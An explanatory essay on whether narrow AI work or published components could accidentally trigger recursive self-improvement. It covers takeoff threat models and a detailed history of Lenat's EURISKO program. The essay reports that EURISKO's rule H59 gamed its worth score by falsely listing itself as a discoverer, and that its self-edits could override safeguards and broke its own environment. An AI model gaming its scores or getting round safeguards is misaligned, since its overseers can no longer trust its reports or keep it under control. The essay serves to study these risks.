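# Can Narrow or Component AI Research Accidentally Enable Recursive Self-Improvement?

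## What recursive self-improvement is, and what would make it an accident

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems and each gain increases the ability to make further gains. Writers on the subject usually imagine someone starting this process deliberately, but most people who work on AI build programs for one job or components that others will use in larger programs. Whether such work could accidentally start RSI depends a good deal on how the terms are defined, and writers define them differently.

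The standard form of the argument comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. Good imagined a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

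For an intelligence explosion to occur, each improved machine must design a better one in turn. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that Good left this repetition implicit. The philosopher David Chalmers later spelled out a premise that would sustain it. According to Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design the next generation. That may be false. If each generation is harder to build than the last, and the extra ability does not make up for the extra difficulty, the series slows down.

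Good's definition covers every intellectual activity, but his conclusion follows from only one of them, the design of machines. His argument would therefore also apply to a limited program that was better than any engineer at designing AI but hopeless at law and poetry. However, Yampolskiy mentions critics who think that a system would need more than human ability merely to "get the ball rolling". Designing AI may also draw on so many other abilities that a program good at it would no longer count as limited.

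Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a limited range of tasks, such as a chess program or a spam filter. A component is a reusable part of an AI system, such as a learning algorithm, a memory module, a code library or a test suite. A cognitive architecture is a design that specifies how parts such as memory, learning and planning fit together into one mind-like system. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, contrasts architecture with content, using the brain as the example. Genes carry a bounded amount of design that wires up the hippocampus, which then encodes a lifetime of memories. Unlike content, which has no fixed limit, architecture is bounded and often a matter of design, so a researcher can write it down and publish it.

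Seed AI, Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to understand and improve itself, is the deliberate case of recursive self-improvement (RSI). According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), his early writing on seed AI established the meaning of RSI as self-improvement that increases a system's capacity to improve, beyond any gain in task performance.

Calling a system narrow describes what it can do, but leaves open how people use its output. Ord lists early cases in which researchers used AI to find better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, and to design a more efficient way of multiplying matrices, which makes up most of the arithmetic inside such networks. Those programs were narrow by any ordinary standard, and their results were useful to people who build AI.

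### What counts as recursive

People call a system "self-improving" when it gets better at a task, when it changes itself, or when its changes make it better at making further changes, but only the last is recursive self-improvement (RSI).

We can split the system into a part T that does the task and a procedure I that improves T. In ordinary machine learning, the procedure I stays fixed while T goes through a series of versions, T₀, T₁, T₂, each ideally better than the last. In recursive self-improvement, the system also changes I, replacing I₀ with a new procedure I₁ that is better at producing the next improvement.

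A review of work on robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), gives the example of a robot learning to pick things up. The rule for choosing which failed grasps need correction is part of the learning procedure, and whoever or whatever revises that rule is the improver. If the robot grasps better, that shows only that T has improved. To show that the learning procedure improved, an experimenter has to find that the new procedure teaches better than the old one. The criterion in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system retains alters how it produces the next improvement. A chatbot that revises its answer three times in one conversation but starts from the same place the next morning doesn't meet this criterion, because it has improved an answer without retaining any change. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving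 AI* (2026) classes this as local improvement, separate from changes that persist and from changes to the updating procedure.

Programs commonly modify themselves, often without improving. Yampolskiy gives the example of a computer virus that keeps rewriting its own code to evade detection software, while its underlying algorithm stays the same.

An optimising compiler comes closer. A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions that a processor can run, and an optimising compiler also looks for faster instructions that give the same result. Since a compiler is itself a program, a programmer can use it to compile its own source code and get a faster compiler. In the simplest case, compiling the source code again with the faster version brings no further gain, because it applies the same rules to the same text and produces the same instructions, only sooner. Yampolskiy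 describes a slightly more generous case, with made-up figures, in which the compiler gains perhaps 20 percent on the first pass, 3 percent on the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. A small second gain is possible if, for instance, the compiler works to a time limit, because a faster compiler can then try more of the optimisations it already has. But the extra speed is of little use for finding further speedups, since the compiler never arrives at a new kind of optimisation.

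DeepMind's program AlphaZero, which beat the strongest existing chess, shogi and Go programs in 2017, is harder to classify. It began with the rules of each game and played against itself. A neural network suggested moves, a search looked ahead from those suggestions and usually found better ones, and training then adjusted the network towards the moves that the search preferred. This created real feedback, because a better network improved the search, which produced better games to train on. Fortune (2025), discussing AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, described the method as one "where AI improves itself through self-play". That description is fair in everyday speech, but people at DeepMind had chosen the search method, the layout of the network and the rule for adjusting it, and none of these changed over millions of games. In the notation above, T improved enormously while I stayed the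 same. Skill at Go could not have improved I either, because it doesn't help a human or a machine design a learning algorithm.

It is also unclear whether adding hardware counts as recursive self-improvement. I. J. Good thought that a machine could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment". Yampolskiy would not count that, because a system that buys more memory of the type it already has can do more work but does not get better at improving itself. To qualify, it would have to engineer a faster type of memory. The distinction is sound, but a system that earned money and spent it on processors might still worry its owners a good deal.

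Writers also differ over how much success the definition should require. Yampolskiy describes a system that "gets better at getting better", but adds that a true RSI system would escape diminishing returns, with improvements that grow more substantial over time. Yampolskiy knew of no working system that met this standard in 2015. Ord uses the term "very inclusively" and counts gains that soon fizzle out. For a question about accidents, a definition between these two seems best. It requires gains to raise the ability to make further gains, and leaves how far the process then runs as an empirical question. The evidence roughly fit this definition in September 2026, when Wu, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They concluded that existing systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, improve how they produce later ones. They found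 no proof of unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement.

### How large the loop is, and how fast

The loop can run through several programs and the people who use them. Good expected that, until somebody built an ultraintelligent machine, people and machines working in very close partnership would achieve the best intellectual feats. For example, one laboratory might publish a better training algorithm. Another might use it to train a model that writes code, and engineers at a third might use that model to build the tools they need to find the next training algorithm. One gain in AI would then have made the next one easier, even though no program had changed its own source code.

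The research loop is the thing to watch in such a case. It is the cycle of proposing, building, testing and adopting improvements to AI, whether people or machines do each step. Yampolskiy calls a loop with people in it indirect RSI, and reserves "direct" for a system responsible for all of its own modifications. He was reluctant to speak of self-improvement at all where human scientists merely use better software, because the scientists themselves don't change. Ord includes situations in which humans still do almost all of the work, so by his definition RSI has already begun, while by the strict definition it would begin only when a system could do without people. A fair amount of the argument about whether RSI is "here" is therefore about which definition to use.

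Takeoff is the usual name for the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human level. In a hard takeoff, this takes minutes to months, which is too fast for people to respond. In a slow takeoff, called a "soft takeoff" in older sources, it takes years or decades. These ranges have changed over time. Yudkowsky's 2001 glossary gives "days or hours" for a hard takeoff, and Yudkowsky thought then that an extremely rapid one was the most likely outcome. Good gave a reason to suspect that the gap between human-level AI and AI far beyond it is small, though this was a guess without a calculation behind it. Good thought that if anyone could build a machine with ordinary human abilities, it was fairly probable that a machine costing twice as much could be ultraintelligent.

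RSI does not imply a hard takeoff. The feedback may be too weak to sustain itself, so each gain leads to a smaller one and progress dies away. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) measures the strength of this feedback with k, the multiplication factor from reactor physics, which here means the average amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement produces. Even strong feedback can be slow if each cycle requires a year of experiments or a new chip factory.

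Ord worries that RSI would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside the companies, and society's ability to understand what was happening. Larger jumps between successive models would also take away the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems.

### Three kinds of accident

An accident here is recursive self-improvement that people helped to cause but did not intend. It need not be a catastrophe, since the loop could stop or do a great deal of good. Several different events fit this definition, and evidence for one may not be evidence for another. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise argues that AI catastrophes beginning in different ways need not share causes or call for the same safeguards.

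In the familiar picture, a team builds a system for some limited purpose, switches it on, and finds it improving itself much faster than anyone expected. Yudkowsky imagined a commercial project that "suddenly finds itself in the middle of a hard takeoff" with most of its safety work still to do. He held that even EURISKO, an early program that could change its own rules, had carried a real though tiny risk of this. He reasoned that the threshold for a takeoff depends on computing power and the system's skill at rewriting its own code, neither of which is connected to how much safety work the team has done.

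To establish that self-improvement is running away, an investigator would have to examine the system itself. A run of quick gains is weak evidence because, as Yudkowsky concedes, such gains may peter out almost immediately. A better test would be to run an early and a late version of the improvement procedure on the same starting program, with the same computing budget, and see which produced the better successor. The investigator would also want a record of what the team had predicted, because a system that does what its designers hoped for is not an accident in this sense, though it may be dangerous.

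In an assembly accident, a team publishes a component, such as a memory module or a test suite that scores programs automatically, and somebody else combines it with other published parts into a system that improves itself. The original team's own system never does. The assembler may do this knowingly, but it is an accident for the people who wrote the parts. Testing the component alone would show very little, because it improves nothing by itself. Its contribution depends on what the assembler already had, whether a substitute existed or could have been written in a week, and how far the project would have got without it. Evidence about this comes mostly from the history of particular projects and is hard to collect in advance.

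In accumulation, separate projects automate parts of AI research until AI does enough of the work for gains to feed further gains. One group speeds up the writing of code, another automates the running of experiments, and a third builds a tool for reading the results. Everyone involved knows what they are making and has a sensible reason to make it, but nobody planned the loop, and there is no moment at which anything runs away. An auditor who tested each program separately could pass every one of them, so the relevant evidence is about laboratories and the field as a whole. It includes how much of each research step AI does, whether people are still the bottleneck, and whether progress has quickened by more than extra money and processors would explain.

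"Nobody planned it" may eventually stop being a fair description. Ord observes that leading AI companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more of the work of designing and building its successor. For a company with that aim, a self-sustaining loop would be a success. It would be an accident only for contributors with other purposes, such as a programmer who wrote a library for running experiments because running them by hand was tedious.

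## EURISKO, a narrow program that changed its own rules

EURISKO is the oldest program that people discuss as a possible case of runaway self-improvement. Douglas Lenat developed it at Stanford University from 1976 into the early 1980s. He wanted a program that made discoveries, and he let it revise its own rules because one of his earlier programs had run out of useful ones. EURISKO eventually worked in eight fields, from number theory to war games, but it was still narrow because in each field it depended on concepts that people had typed in beforehand.

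### AM, the program that ran dry

The earlier program, AM, was Lenat's doctoral project and searched for interesting ideas in mathematics. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory (the study of collections of objects) and several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting operation, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look for extreme examples, which included numbers with only two divisors, the primes.

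AM defined each concept with a short program, written in the language Lisp, that checked whether something was an example of the concept. The program for a set of sets, for instance, checked that something was a set and that all its members were sets. AM made new concepts by altering these programs. If it replaced "set" with "list" in that definition, it got a working test for lists of lists, and it could then look for examples and patterns. Lenat (1983) later wrote in *EURISKO* that AM was really exploring short Lisp programs, many of which happened to mean something in mathematics.

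After about 200 discoveries, AM started doing silly things, such as defining numbers that were both odd and even. Johnson reports that the share of good concepts fell from 62.5 percent to less than 10 percent. Lenat suspected that heuristics written for sets worked poorly for arithmetic, and when he added some new ones by hand, the share rose slightly. He then set out to build a program that could find new heuristics itself.

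### Rules that work on other rules

EURISKO stored each concept in a record called a unit, with labelled slots. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had slots for the categories it belonged to, for whoever or whatever had created the unit, and for its worth on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The gun's worth started at 500. It fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to make the gun harmless.

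Heuristics were units too, with their own slots and worth scores. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might be relevant, another held a fuller test, and others held the actions to take. Because heuristics had the same form as concepts such as the energy gun, a heuristic that could modify, generalise or delete concepts could do the same to other heuristics, or to itself.

Three nested loops determined what EURISKO did next. The outer loop chose a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic had an agenda, a list of tasks with reasons for doing them. The middle loop took the task with the highest rating, checked whether its reasons still held, and put it back if its rating had dropped below the next task's. The inner loop gathered the heuristics attached to the task's concept, or to more general concepts, and ran them until they finished or used up their allotted time and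 memory. EURISKO then recorded the outcome. A failed task usually went back on the agenda, along with new tasks that might help it succeed.

Lenat describes one case in which the program edited a rule called H12. H12 had succeeded many times, and a general heuristic recommended trying to generalise anything with such a record, so the program added the task "generalise H12" to its agenda. When it reached that task, it applied another heuristic, which changed the AND joining the conditions in H12's quick test to OR, so that any one condition would be enough. The program saved the result as a new rule.

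The new rule passed its quick test much more often than H12 had, but passed the full test no more often, so the extra attempts were wasted. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, another prohibited generalising the quick test at all, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO gave each only some chance of being followed and tracked the results. The first prohibition and a variant of the second became permanent.

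This was recursive, since EURISKO had changed part of its own improvement procedure and kept the change. But the change only helped it avoid one kind of bad edit. EURISKO also never managed to improve its control loops. Lenat had stored them as units so that the program could rewrite them, but he reports that rewriting them "has always resulted in bugs".

### The fleets and the circuits

EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron, a game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 ships. Each ship had about 50 design parameters, and the rules ran to well over a hundred pages. Lenat added 146 units by hand to describe the game and supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun.

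EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and looked for differences that might explain the result. It then proposed several rules that would each have favoured the winning design, and checked them against records of past battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that followed one and broke the others. Its alterations were random at first, but the rules it kept increasingly limited which ones it tried. Johnson puts the total at about 10,000 battles.

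The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical tournament battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and its opponent with 15, and four more exchanges finished the opponent off. EURISKO also found loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so the program designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them crews of 101. The first hit left 100 people, still enough to run the ship.

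The fleet won the national tournament in 1981. The organisers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with a very different fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. Johnson quotes Lenat as saying that the organisers would have ended the tournaments if he had won a third time, so he stopped entering.

The second win is better evidence of self-improvement. Lenat told Johnson that the final rules for 1982 came out only about a week before the tournament, which would not have been long enough to find a winning fleet in 1981. EURISKO could reuse general heuristics from 1981, including one that favoured nearly extreme designs over fully extreme ones. So earlier gains apparently made later ones easier, at least within one game. But the two years were not a controlled comparison, because the rules had changed and Lenat had another year of experience.

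It is also hard to separate the program's work from Lenat's. After every 12 hours or so of machine time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. That comes to roughly a hundred inspections over the 1,300 hours EURISKO spent on the game. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. He did much of the work of deciding which changes to keep, which is an essential part of any self-improving process.

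Circuit design took about ten times as many hours. Lenat worked with James Gibbons, a Stanford professor, on chips with several layers of components. EURISKO began by combining materials and electric fields, and quickly rediscovered well-known devices such as the MOSFET, a common type of transistor. Gibbons thought this level was too detailed and had EURISKO work with paths of electric current instead. Heuristics about symmetry then produced a compact device that computed two logical functions at once. About one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. A better circuit could in principle have led to faster computers for running EURISKO, but only after people had engineered and manufactured it.

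The work on Lisp came closest to direct self-improvement, since EURISKO was written in Lisp. The program found that EQ, a fast test of whether two things are the same object, was a special case of EQUAL, a slower test of whether they have the same contents. It went through its own code and swapped one for the other. Some of the swaps made EURISKO faster, but most of those from EQUAL to EQ introduced errors. It also discovered how to overwrite parts of Lisp's basic symbols, which wrecked the environment it was running in.

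### The rule that took the credit

One of the first heuristics that EURISKO created, H59, soon had a worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat and his colleagues were excited, but they could not see what made it so useful. They watched it run and found that H59 had made no discoveries of its own and was adding its name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic made a highly rated conjecture.

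This was hard to prevent, because the rules had full access to EURISKO's code and could have altered any safeguard written there. Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Another heuristic was that all heuristics created by the machine were terrible and should be deleted. By luck, that heuristic was one of the first EURISKO deleted.

A program that raises its scores without getting better is unlikely to set off runaway self-improvement, because its apparent gains don't help it make further gains. But the incidents still bear on the risk of an accident, because Lenat had not foreseen either rule and understood H59 only after monitoring it closely. He could do that because the rules were readable and EURISKO took hours to produce a handful of them.

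### Why progress stalled

Lenat and the computer scientist John Seely Brown analysed both programs in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984). They conclude that AM's early success depended on how it represented its concepts. Lisp has deep connections with mathematics, so useful mathematical ideas tend to have short definitions in Lisp, and a small change to a short definition often gives another useful idea. As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a random change to code that long usually ruins it.

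In Lenat's early attempts, each heuristic consisted mainly of an IF part and a THEN part, and many of these were more than a page long. When AM's methods altered them, the results were almost always useless. Lenat then split the code among dozens of specialised slots, which reduced the average piece from 60 lines to 3. After that, small changes began to produce sensible heuristics.

Lenat found that EURISKO needed a new type of slot for about every seven heuristics it discovered, or it would eventually get stuck again. The program could define some of these types itself, but rarely did, and people had developed much of the original set over six years. The process was slow. In one mathematics run of about 500 hours, EURISKO considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, of which 11 were valuable heuristics and 7 were new types of slot. None of the heuristics was both powerful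 and specific to set theory or number theory.

Ken Haase at MIT partly rebuilt both programs and found a different obstacle. In *Discovery Systems* (1987), he argues that discovery continues only if a program can use its new concepts as raw material for more. The way AM arrived at numbers broke this cycle. AM had a test for whether two lists were equal and a looser test for whether they were the same size. It used a heuristic to find a way to make any two lists of the same size equal, which was to replace every item with the letter T. A list of three things became T, T, T. Lenat recognised these lists as numbers and named them.

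The heuristic never worked again because it could recognise only a few simple ways of changing a list, and the strings of Ts had no further structure for it to examine. AM had reached arithmetic by a step it could not repeat, and a person had supplied part of the meaning. According to Haase, such dead ends contributed significantly to AM's failure.

Both explanations are plausible, but neither had much testing. Lenat admitted that his account was circular, because he had drawn his criteria for success from the same projects he was using them to explain. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. Haase's rebuilding, though incomplete, provided some of this follow-up.

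### The 2009 quarrel over rebuilding it

Lenat never released EURISKO's source code. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, proposed an open-source version. The post, apparently written without knowledge of Haase's work, complained that nobody had seriously tried to confirm Lenat's results. It also suggested that the program might be a "gigantic case of Clever Hans", the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's body language.

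Yudkowsky replied that he was glad the code was unpublished and that rebuilding the program would not be a service to humanity. Another commenter asked whether the distance between "ooh, cool" and "oh, shit" was really so short. Yudkowsky answered that anything marginally cooler than earlier self-modifying programs had a noticeable chance of going badly. He said that if people kept making such programs slightly better, one would eventually be dangerous, but he did not know how many steps that would take.

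This argument requires only that nobody could say how close EURISKO was to a takeoff, and nobody in the discussion could. But it applies to almost any advance in software. One commenter pointed out that by this reasoning the invention of computing was also a step toward a takeoff.

Yudkowsky objected more specifically to EURISKO's method of keeping whatever seemed to work. He thought a safe self-improving AI would need a precise theory of its own intelligence to determine what each change would do. He did not think EURISKO itself had gone far enough to be dangerous, but he considered it a first step in the wrong direction. Lenat's experience partly supports him, since H59 was the sort of rule that survives when a program keeps whatever scores well.

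Several people replied that AI was nowhere near the danger point. One cited a 2005 paper from a leading conference in which a program used reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, to control a simulated monkey in a playroom of five by five squares. The commenter did not expect this program to escape and take over the world. That was a fair judgement, but the program was a poor guide to the potential of reinforcement learning, which DeepMind used twelve years later to train AlphaZero. Another commenter worried that a team might suddenly make AI much more capable by finding the right combination of existing methods, a version of the argument that a single missing component could be enough.

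Others criticized the secrecy. One called it "security by obscurity", a programmers' term for relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, and argued that careful researchers should know at least as much as reckless ones so that they could respond. This argument makes sense if knowing about a dangerous program helps people defend against it in time, but it is much less convincing for a hard takeoff. Secrecy also had not prevented Haase from rebuilding much of the program.

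Someone also suggested rebuilding EURISKO but restricting it to mathematics. It would output only proofs, and its memory would be wiped after every run. An opponent replied that people who learned how it worked could adapt it to less restricted uses, and would want to, because a program limited to proofs would not be very useful. The supporter answered that this was an argument against working on any kind of AI, or even talking about it.

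The commenter rwallace objected most angrily, calling dangerous AI "pure science fiction" and saying that progress really had been strangled. rwallace argued that humanity could not survive indefinitely on one planet with dwindling resources, and would need smarter software to develop the technology to change that. In rwallace's view, scaring talented people away from ambitious projects could therefore be fatal.

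A critic divided this argument into six conditions that all had to hold, guessed a probability for each and multiplied them to get about 1 in 50,000. The lowest guess, 1 percent, was for the chance that fear of AI would disrupt the necessary research. Most of the other guesses were equally rough. The same method would also lower the estimated probability of the outcome Yudkowsky worried about, because someone would have to rebuild the program, others would have to keep improving it, and one of the improvements would have to cross the threshold before anybody noticed the danger.

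### The recovered code

Lenat died in August 2023. That November, a programmer who uses the name White_Flame searched for filenames mentioned in Lenat's thesis and found the files in SAILDART, an archive of Stanford's old AI laboratory computers, including AM, EURISKO and material for Traveller. White_Flame explains in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* that a password had protected the files while Lenat was alive.

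Another programmer then ran EURISKO "with almost no changes" on a modern version of the Lisp system Lenat had used. seveno4's *EURISKO* provides the code and instructions for running it but reports no discoveries, old or new. The recovered version may also differ from the one that won the tournaments, because the files come from Lenat's Stanford account and he did the Traveller runs on Xerox machines.

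Nobody seems to have repeated the Traveller win either. *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* (2013), another LessWrong post, proposed trying to match it with standard machine learning and genetic programming, in which a computer repeatedly varies programs and keeps the best, but gave no results. Its writer suspected that the game was simply vulnerable to anyone who simulated enough battles. In *Eurisko and TCS*, a discussion among Traveller players, someone who had written a battle simulator said that running fleets against each other quickly showed which changes helped.

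Lenat's own paper contains evidence both for and against the importance of EURISKO's changes to its own rules. The game's designers had used a mathematical model to look for the best fleet and settled on about twenty huge ships, so using a computer did not guarantee finding the winning design. But the runner-up in 1981 had a fleet similar to EURISKO's, though less extreme. If another entrant could get that close without EURISKO, the win is weak evidence that changing its own rules gave the program any special power.

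EURISKO ran for thousands of hours without a takeoff, but that alone is weak evidence of how close it came. Even if the hundred or so sessions on Traveller had been independent trials with the same chance of a takeoff, the absence of one would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a chance above about 3 percent per session. The sessions were not independent, because each began with the rules left by the last one, after Lenat had removed those he disliked.

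The reasons EURISKO stalled are much better evidence that the risk was small. It broke its control code whenever it tried to improve that code, and it needed a steady supply of new slots and hand-entered concepts. More hours on the same computer would probably not have changed that. But these were limitations of one design. A program that could reliably write working code, as the self-editing agents of the 2020s often can, would not have the first limitation.

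## The argument that one missing component could be enough

EURISKO stalled because it kept needing things that it could not reliably produce, such as new types of slot and working control code. Suppose that a later program lacked only one such thing. A researcher who supplied it for an unrelated purpose might then start RSI by accident. The argument that this could happen has four premises:

1. The ability to do AI research depends on several parts, and each part makes the others more valuable.
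2. Work on narrow AI may already have produced most of those parts.
3. Nobody has a theory of intelligence that would show which part is the last.
4. Enough hardware and data already exist to scale up a completed system quickly.

Most of this argument comes from Yudkowsky, who debated the economist Robin Hanson in blog posts in late 2008. The posts later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), in which "foom" means a sudden rise in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky thought a single AI could pull far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours. Hanson mainly doubted that one system could get so far ahead.

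### Why the last part might matter most

Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days and has ten steps of ten days each, such as reading earlier work, writing code and analysing results. A new component cuts one step from ten days to one. If people still do the other nine steps at their usual speed, the project takes 91 days, and research runs about 1.1 times as fast. But if the other nine steps are already instant, the component cuts the project from ten days to one, which raises the total speed-up over the original 100 days from 10 times to 100 times.

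The component saves nine days in both cases, which is 9% of a 100-day project but 90% of a ten-day one. An engineer who tested the component while people were still doing all the other work could reasonably conclude that it hardly mattered.

The example is extreme because no real step is instant. If the other nine steps each ran at ten times human speed, the project would take 19 days without the component and ten with it, so the total speed-up would rise from about 5-fold to 10-fold. Even a 100-fold speed-up would not be RSI unless the faster research made later research faster still.

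Parts interact more strongly when a failure in one ruins the work of the others. An AI system might have to get ten steps right in a row to complete a project. If it succeeds 99 percent of the time at nine of them but only 10 percent of the time at the tenth, it completes about 9 percent of its projects. Raising the tenth step's success rate to 99 percent would increase that to about 90 percent.

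Yudkowsky suspected that general intelligence might be like a machine that "becomes far more powerful once the last gear is added". He saw weak evidence for this in the fact that humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA and have broadly similar brains, but have very different achievements. He also saw two problems with the comparison. The two lineages separated long enough ago for many small adaptations to add up, and every ancestor had to survive with the brain it had, so none can literally have been missing a gear. A few final changes might still have made a large difference, perhaps by letting the brain model and control itself. But if the important change was in motivation, such as greater curiosity, he would not expect AI development to show the same jump.

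Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated the same comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks chimpanzees are nearly useless at human work because evolution never selected them for usefulness. AI developers do try to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. Yudkowsky replied that evolution did not select humans for building nuclear plants either. It selected them for things like making hand axes and outwitting one another, and the resulting abilities also extended to nuclear engineering. He concluded that a fairly small change in design can produce abilities in many fields at once.

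A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, a LessWrong post arguing against a sudden takeoff, made the related point that general arguments for smooth improvement in intelligence would also seem to rule out humans' lead over other animals, which plainly exists. Still, that lead is one case, and it took evolution millions of years to produce. Christiano's explanation also gives good reason to think that AI developers would find a valuable change sooner than evolution did, because they are looking for it.

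### How many of the parts already exist

A system could have nearly all the necessary parts and still look unimpressive. In the 2021 discussion, Yudkowsky argued that a program with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95 percent of the ability of a program with all 20. His example was AlphaGo, which added little to earlier AI techniques but played Go much better than the trend had suggested. This makes the premise hard to test, because if a program with 19 of the insights performs about as badly as one with two, researchers can't tell from its performance how many are missing.

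Narrow research has supplied some important parts. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, and tested it mainly on translation. Few people would have seen a translation program as a step toward automating AI research.

Hanson thought the full list was much longer than 20. His example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Few groups have had a better chance to start a cycle of tools improving tools, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern tools would have made much difference to Engelbart. In his view, good tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come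 from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky instead blamed weak recursion, meaning that the team's output did too little to improve its ability to produce more.

Research on language models gives some support to both of them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested how much various innovations had reduced the computing power needed for training. Most had small effects. Together, these small innovations improved training efficiency less than tenfold and accounted for less than a tenth of the total improvement, according to MIT FutureTech's summary of the research, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Most of the improvement came from a few innovations that help more as computing power grows, including the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer.

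Even so, the transformer was not enough by itself. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of brain-like AI, gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). OpenAI spent roughly $43,000 on training its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, a program called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Both used transformers. Byrnes roughly attributes the drop to a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 8 from better data, and 2.5 from tuning for the hardware. These factors multiply, as the argument assumes, but none dominates.

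Byrnes admits that he has no experience training language models, and people who do may disagree with him. He quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year. Amodei described frequent gains of about 1.2 times, occasional gains of about 2 times, and a very rare gain of about 10 times. This resembles Hanson's 2008 guess that many insights are narrow in scope and a few are very wide. A single component can therefore matter a great deal, though most won't.

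Hanson also thought researchers overrated architecture. He took this view from Lenat, who had concluded from EURISKO that AI programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat then spent decades on Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. If a mind needs an enormous amount of knowledge, one clever component can't complete it. Yudkowsky dismissed Cyc as mostly "fake knowledge". He suggested replacing all its English names with random symbols to see what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well after such a change, but he thought Cyc would have almost nothing left. Hanson answered that a person whose words had all become random symbols couldn't hold a conversation either.

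Language models have since shown that Lenat was right that knowledge is important but wrong about how to supply it. They learned it from text using a general learning algorithm, so nobody had to type it in fact by fact. But most recent progress in AI software might come from better data rather than better algorithms, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. If so, the missing component may be a body of examples that takes years to collect.

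### How parts spread between projects

Yudkowsky's sudden takeoff requires one project to get the last component and keep its lead. Hanson expected rivals to copy it. In 2008 he listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the rest. Information leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, and he thought both had become more common since farming and industry began. A "lumpy" design, in which quality depends on a few crucial choices, widens the gap.

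Yudkowsky replied that AI systems are hard to share. Two programs with different architectures store what they learn in different forms, so he thought it would usually be easier for each to learn from raw data than to use the other's knowledge. He noted that nobody writing a new AI program at the time bought ready-made knowledge to put inside it.

Hanson has been closer to right about sharing. Programmers now routinely build on language models that other people trained, and developers use the output of large models to train small ones. This makes it harder for one group to keep a lead, which is reassuring, but it also raises the risk of an assembly accident, because a group that finds the last part can probably get the others easily.

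Yudkowsky also doubted that a collection of specialised AIs could do research at all. He thought that a system able to do biology research as well as a person would need a whole mind, and could then learn many other jobs. He compared an AI that could do only biology research to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. His claim is awkward for anyone who fears narrow AI, because it implies that a system good enough to automate research would no longer be narrow.

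In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, takes almost the opposite view. He describes advanced AI as a growing set of services, each of which performs particular tasks and some of which develop new services. Since AI research is itself made up of tasks, companies can automate more and more of it, and AI technology can improve recursively without any program rewriting itself. Drexler thinks self-modifying agents have no natural role in this process, because by the time people could easily build strong ones, they would already have superintelligent services for the same work.

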